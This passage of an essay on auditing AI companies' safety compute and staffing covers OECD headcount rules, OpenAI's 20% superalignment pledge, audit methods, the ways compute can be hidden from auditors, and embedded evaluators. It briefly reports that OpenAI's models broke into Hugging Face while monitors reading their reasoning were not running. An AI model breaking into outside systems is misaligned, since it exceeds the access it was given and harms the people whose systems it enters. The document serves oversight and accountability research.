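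The OECD's rules for counting research staff could be applied to AI safety staff with little change. There are three common ways to count heads in a year: the number on a given date, the average over the year, or everyone who did the work at any point. If OpenAI started a year with 30 AGI safety staff, the figure Daniel Kokotajlo gave, then lost 14 and hired 12 (a hypothetical figure), the three counts would be 28 at the end of the year, about 29 and 42. The OECD prefers a given date, and warns that counting everyone during the year can count the same person twice. Counting everyone would also let a company say "42 people worked on AGI safety this year" even if it never employed more than 30 at once.

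The OECD wants full-time equivalents as well as headcounts, and calculates them over a year:

*full-time equivalent = hours spent on the function ÷ hours in a normal full-time year*

Someone who spends 30% of a full-time year on research counts as 0.3 full-time equivalents. Someone who spends 40% of their time on it but works for only half the year counts as 0.2. Nobody can count as more than 1, so the full-time equivalents for a year cannot exceed the number of people who did any of the work during that year. If a report's figures show otherwise, at least one of them is wrong.

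An annual figure can miss changes during the year, though. If all 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team had worked on alignment full time until the team closed in mid-May 2024 and then switched to products, the figure for 2024 would have been about nine full-time equivalents, but a December headcount would have been zero. Anyone asking about a team that closed needs both the annual figure and a year-end headcount.

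The OECD leaves people who spend less than a tenth of a year on research out of both totals. This would stop a company with 400 engineers who each spend two hours a week on safety checks from claiming 400 safety staff. But those checks add up to the work of 20 people on 40-hour weeks, so it would be better to report them separately than to ignore them. Companies also need a rule for which support staff to count. An accountant who works only for one research team counts as research staff, but the company's general accounting department does not. Similarly, an AI company would count an engineer who builds tools for the alignment team, but not one who maintains the whole cluster.

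Companies can estimate how researchers spend their time even without timesheets. Statistical offices often survey university staff, who divide their weeks between teaching and research. AI companies also have detailed records of their employees' work. To measure how much of its AI research Claude was doing, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 凤凰网 reports. A company could classify a similar sample by whether each task was safety research. It would still have to estimate how long the tasks took, since 100 short code reviews might take less time than one experiment.

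### Questions for former employees

Former employees should answer the same kind of questions, starting with which period they are describing. Someone who left in February 2024 has no direct knowledge of the budget in April. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the Superalignment team's compute shortage began. Knowing when each of them joined would help explain why, because someone who arrived in October could have missed the first budget.

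The next question is how the sources know. A source may have seen the team's budget or heard about it from a colleague. A source who gives a percentage should also explain how they learned the company's total. A reporter could often publish these details without identifying anyone, for example by writing that four of six sources had seen the quarterly budget.

Finally, which teams does the figure cover? A source might mean the Superalignment team, everyone working on superintelligence alignment, or all of OpenAI's safety staff. A source who means only the Superalignment team should also say whether they know what other teams were running.

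Company officials can also have gaps in their knowledge. The OECD notes that a research manager usually understands best what counts as research, a finance officer knows the spending, and a human resources officer knows the staff. Because a questionnaire may have to pass through all three departments, the OECD recommends that one person coordinate the answers. An executive who signs a letter without checking the usage logs may know less about a team's compute than a researcher who left the year before.

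### The senators' question, rewritten

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its 20% commitment. "Yes" would have been a complete answer even if OpenAI had not yet done anything to meet the commitment.

The senators could have asked for more. Besides OpenAI's announcement, their footnote cited Kahn's article, which quotes three different schedules that the 20% might have meant. They also knew how to ask for documents, because their twelfth question requested documentation of how OpenAI would meet a separate set of commitments it had made to the White House. A better first question would have been:

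In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. How many H100-equivalent GPU-hours was this, and which contracts and orders did OpenAI include? Was there a schedule for using them, and if so, what was it, who approved it, and when? For each quarter up to 30 June 2024, how many GPU-hours did OpenAI allocate to the Superalignment team, and how many did the team use? In each of those quarters, how many did other teams use on superintelligence alignment, and for which projects, excluding work to improve current products or prevent their misuse? How many GPU-hours did the Superalignment team request beyond its budget, and how many of those did OpenAI refuse? If OpenAI cannot answer any part, it should say which part and why.

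Jason Kwon's reply would not have answered any of these questions. He described the commitment and wrote that OpenAI continued to uphold it, but gave no GPU-hours, schedule or list of projects.

If OpenAI had objected that its total compute was a trade secret, the senators could have accepted answers as percentages of the promised amount. An answer such as "By 30 June 2024, we had used 4% of the promised GPU-hours" would not reveal to competitors how many GPU-hours OpenAI had. But OpenAI could give that answer only if it had calculated the promised amount, and the senators would also have wanted to know whether it had.

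The rewritten question is long, and the OECD advises keeping questionnaires to the minimum. If the senators had room for only one sentence, they could have asked, "What percentage of the GPU-hours you promised in July 2023 had your teams used on superintelligence alignment by 30 June 2024?" This version omits the schedule and the refused requests, but a bare "yes" wouldn't answer it. A good way to test such a question before sending it is to draft the most evasive truthful reply and see whether it would pass as an answer.

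### One dispute, three sets of records

A hypothetical company has contracts for 400 million GPU-hours and promises to spend 20% of them over four years on research into controlling superintelligent AI. Two years later, former members of its alignment team say the team got far less than 20% and that managers turned down its requests. The company replies that it is keeping its promise.

According to the records, the promised amount was 80 million GPU-hours and the alignment team has used 4 million of them, or 5%, so the former employees are right about their team. Whether the company is breaking its promise depends on the remaining answers. The table gives three invented versions of those answers, in millions of GPU-hours.

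| Record after two years | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due under the approved schedule | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| Used by the alignment team | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Used by other teams on the same problem | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Total used | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Requested by the alignment team beyond its budget | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Refused | 1 | 27 | 27 |

In version A, the records support the company. The chief executive approved the schedule a week before the announcement, and it leaves 90% of the compute for the last two years, when the company expects to have methods worth running at scale. The company has already reserved the chips. Its teams have used 2 million GPU-hours more than the schedule required, and the project descriptions show that the other teams' work was about superintelligent AI. Managers refused a third of the alignment team's requests, the same proportion as for other research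 teams. The former employees told the truth about their own compute but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The company is partly to blame for the confusion because it could have shown them the schedule.

In Version B, the former employees are right. The approved schedule spreads the compute evenly, so 40 million GPU-hours were due by now, and the company has provided an eighth of them. Managers refused 90% of what the team requested and gave the chips to a product launch. The company has a second schedule that leaves most of the compute until the end, but it was written three days after the first newspaper report.

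The schedule matters more here than the usage logs. If the company in version A had approved the even schedule, the same 10 million GPU-hours would have been a quarter of what it owed, and it would have been breaking its promise.

Version C has the early schedule from version A and the refused requests from version B. The company is keeping its promise so far, having used 9 million GPU-hours when only 8 million were due. But it refused the alignment team 27 million GPU-hours for long-term experiments. According to the records, it used them to test whether its next model, due for release within months, could help people make biological weapons.

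Both sides accept all of these numbers and still disagree. The former employees think the company should have started the long-term experiments sooner, because methods for controlling superintelligence may take years to develop. The company thinks it had to deal with the more immediate danger first. They disagree partly about how soon superintelligence will arrive, and time may show who was right. But two people who expected it in the same year could still disagree about how much a likely, limited harm next year matters compared with a small chance of a much worse one later, and they couldn't settle that with budget files or usage logs.

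## How could outsiders check the answers?

A company could answer all of these questions and still be mistaken or lying, so its critics would need a way to check the answers against records they normally can't see. Dean and Larsen proposed one of the most detailed methods on 17 November 2026. They designed it to let companies prove that they have slowed their capabilities research, but the same records would also show how much compute went to safety.

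### From a log to a published share

The method has four steps, and the first is to log everything the company's chips do. Dean and Larsen sort the work into four kinds: research, serving customers, the company's own use of its models, and monitoring. The log records the basic details of each job, plus some that depend on the kind of work. For a customer's request, the company notes whether it later trains on the conversation. When staff use a model, the entry links to any research jobs the model launched, and a monitor's entry links to the work it was checking.

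The second step turns the log into totals. The company converts all its GPU-hours to one unit, and AI systems and human reviewers classify each job as capabilities work or not. Dean and Larsen's sample log includes a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 2.53, that is about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours.

The company also has to estimate how much of its capacity was idle, so an auditor can check whether logged work and idle time add up to the total. For example, 100,000 chips can supply 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the log shows 30 million hours of work and the company estimates that 2 million were idle, 1.6 million are unaccounted for. That is nearly 5% of the total, more than the whole share for non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example.

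Third, the company would publish the breakdown, the randomly sampled projects, its conversion rates, an estimate of its error, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen want this disclosure to carry legal risk. They would first make it part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully if they could be punished for errors.

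Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. A perfect log of 90,000 chips would establish the first even if the company had another 10,000 elsewhere.

### Where compute can hide

Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat the method. In their diagram, five affect job logging and two affect classification. They worry most about misclassified capabilities work and external compute, meaning work done for the company on someone else's chips.

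*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) gives an example of how a company's compute logs could be incomplete. The company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with AI and send back the best results. The outside firm would own the chips, so the company might never log their use.

This would also raise the company's safety share. If 6 of its 100 research chips do safety work, the share is 6%. If it then hires a supplier to generate the data that 40 of the other chips had been generating, and rents those 40 chips to customers, the share rises to 10% (6 ÷ 60) with no more safety research than before. This can happen without anyone lying, since buying data is normal for an AI company.

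Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state that they aren't using either loophole. A false denial would be easier to punish than silence. The AI Futures Project would go further and have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that an executive could still lie in the disclosure, or that a group of employees could hide compute from their own leadership. Interviews with staff would help, especially if the law protected whistleblowers, because hiding a large amount of compute for long would probably require many people to cooperate. AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify some compute limits if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

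### How reliable is the 6%?

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. Their estimate of a 6% error assumes additional auditing measures.

This forecast for a proposed system is based on an analysis of possible attacks and countermeasures rather than on errors found in real audits. The researchers published the proposal quickly because they considered it urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail". The true error could easily be twice the forecast.

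One proposal would cap capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027. If a company reported 15% but the figure was off by 6% of all compute, it might really be using 21%. That would break the cap but still be far below the 66% that capabilities work takes up in the proposal's example without a slowdown.

With the same error, an auditor couldn't use OpenAI's company-wide totals to check its July 2023 pledge. By Epoch AI's estimates, 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 102,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost as much as the whole company had at the end of 2023, and about five times the 20% of 2023 capacity that the pledge may have required. The auditor would have to review the superintelligence alignment projects individually, which would be less work than classifying everything OpenAI runs.

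Outside estimates of a company's total, such as Epoch AI's, are too rough to show that a disclosure left out 6%.

### Who can get the records?

Auditors need access to a company's internal records, whatever method they use. There are at least five ways to get it, and only some of them work without the company's consent.

| Route | Can it force a company to hand over records? | Who sees them? | Main weakness |
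|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | The evaluators | The company sets the terms |
| State attorneys general | Yes, in an investigation | Their offices | They need a possible breach of the law or an agreement |
| Lawsuits | Yes, if relevant to the case | The parties, and the public if they come up at trial | The legal claims determine what is relevant |
| Congress | Yes, if a committee issues a subpoena | The committee, which may publish them | Members rarely get that far |
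| Financial filings | No | Everyone sees the filing, but not the records behind it | The company may leave safety resources out |

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

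Since Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor its published measurements, they could in principle check its 6% safety share.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first published assessment, shows what outsiders might learn from such a check. It covers how much AI speeds up the company's research, not safety's share of compute. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

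METR secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a report that doesn't disclose its redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

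A safety share might be less likely to be redacted, because Anthropic has already published one. The list of projects counted in that share would be harder to publish, and most of the possible disagreement is about that list.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. He also points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

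The last objection is the most serious for a dispute over resources. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors when they ask for an embarrassing document, but an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement. The arrangement still has some value because ending it would bring bad publicity. Anthropic and other companies have also signed an accord with the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

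Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by developers. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has safety claims in mind, but the approach also suits claims about compute. An evaluator could easily test "our teams have used 40 million of the promised GPU-hours", but would need the terms defined before testing "we continue to uphold our commitment". Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions.

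### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled the company that builds its models. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring.

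Two of the concessions appear relevant to a dispute over safety resources. The first requires the corporation to give the nonprofit the money and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. This covers the nonprofit's own work, including overseeing the corporation, but not a budget for alignment research. OpenAI could therefore comply fully while giving its alignment researchers very few chips.

The second requires OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress toward its mission. OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. Not For Private Gain listed eight topics the report should cover, and compute for safety research wasn't one of them. It did call for specific numbers on the resources OpenAI gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, because no one could track those resources over time from a general description.

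That committee may be able to learn more about safety compute than outsiders can. It oversees how the company develops and releases models and can halt a release. However, its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. If compute allocation isn't one of them, the committee may have little say over it.

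The attorneys general have more power than these concessions suggest. They can investigate suspected breaches of state law and demand documents, as they can with other companies. They can also enforce the specific promises in the agreements, but they would probably need some reason to connect a compute budget to one of those promises.

### What the lawsuits can reveal

Parties to an American lawsuit can demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which the jury decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2026, therefore revealed some information that the company hadn't volunteered. Rosie Campbell described what happened to her team, and Greg Brockman said how much OpenAI expected to spend on compute in total.

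Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said OpenAI hadn't resisted. This is good evidence that the committee could obtain information and act on it, although Kolter was describing his own committee and his testimony doesn't include details of either formal request.

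Nobody seems to have given the jury a figure for safety compute, a schedule for the July 2023 pledge or a count of alignment staff. Musk's lawyers could argue his complaint about OpenAI's charitable purpose without showing how many GPU-hours the Superalignment team had used. The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI kept the pledge.

California's suit, filed in November 2026, followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit doesn't depend on the 20% pledge, but safety resources could still come up in the case. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the tests involved. If the state asks why, the answer might involve cost, staffing or an oversight, and budget records would help to show which.

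Even then, the public might not see those records. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential, and many cases settle before trial.

### Congress and investors

The five senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 couldn't force it to give a number, because their letter was only a request. A congressional committee can subpoena documents or testimony, and can question a witness further if they avoid answering, but enough of its members would have to care about the answer.

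A safety share in a financial filing would be more credible than the same number in a blog post, because the company faces legal liability for what it says in the filing. But Anthropic doesn't have to include a safety share in its stock-market filing just because critics want one, and neither would OpenAI in a future filing. Investors may be more interested in whether the company has enough compute for its customers.

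The best arrangement would probably combine these routes. A company would publish a figure in a document that carries liability, and evaluators with access would check the records behind it. If the evaluators reported a problem, a regulator or court could demand the records.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

The basic reporting shouldn't be too expensive for a large developer, though companies could object to the cost of all these measures together. Anthropic calculated a safety share for one week in July, so it must already have records of which jobs ran and some way to classify them. Publishing 30 sampled projects every two weeks would mean 780 descriptions a year. If an auditor spent two hours checking each one, the work would take 1,560 hours a year, less than one full-time job.

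Searching for hidden compute would cost considerably more, as would the extra measures behind the 6% estimate. That expense makes sense when a company has a lot to gain from cheating, such as under a legal cap. For a voluntary safety figure, a simpler audit is probably enough.

The secrecy objection is stronger. Anthropic says it can't share compute information publicly because it is commercially sensitive. Publishing percentages would only partly hide the absolute numbers, because a competitor with a good estimate of the total could work them out. A detailed list of projects might also reveal which research ideas the company finds promising.

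One way to protect secrets is to let evaluators see them but publish only their conclusions. Another is to process the data on site. The draft design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would add monitoring equipment to existing data centres, and only information that both sides had agreed on in advance would leave the building. The design is meant for agreements between rival countries, which trust each other far less than a company trusts an auditor it has invited in. It wouldn't help with a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

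The hardest objection to answer is that a company can follow the rules of a measurement without doing what the measurement is for. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in counting compute already create loopholes in laws that depend on it. They want accounting standards that are hard to game but don't discourage companies from reducing risks. These aims can conflict. If, to prevent cheating, a rule counted all safety testing as capabilities work, a company close to its cap would have a reason to test less.

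To avoid the classification problem, the AI Futures Project suggests that the government require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and, with limited exceptions, to publish the code and results. Auditors would mostly need to check that the work was public. A company would have little reason to use this compute for capabilities research, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors.

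Researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods because publishing the work would reveal them, and this could make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, allow auditors to approve further redactions, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% if the system worked. A company could also fill its quota with pointless experiments. Publication would make that embarrassing, but an auditor might still have to judge whether the research was any good.

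### People are easier to count than purposes

Headcount claims need much less auditing than some other claims about safety resources. Payroll records show who worked for a company on a given date, and staff directories usually show their teams. If a company says that 100 people work on safety, an auditor could choose 20 of them at random and ask what they did last month. If 30 of the 100 did no safety work, the chance that the sample would include none of them is less than 0.1%.

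Chips are fairly easy to count too, because they are physical objects that somebody has to buy, install and power. The United Nations (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Allocation is harder to verify than amount, but an auditor can find out which team ran a job.

Purpose is harder to check, for headcounts as well as compute. The 20 people in the sample might all truthfully say they spent the month testing whether a model follows instructions. The auditor could confirm every name, date and GPU-hour and still have to decide whether that work was safety research or product development.
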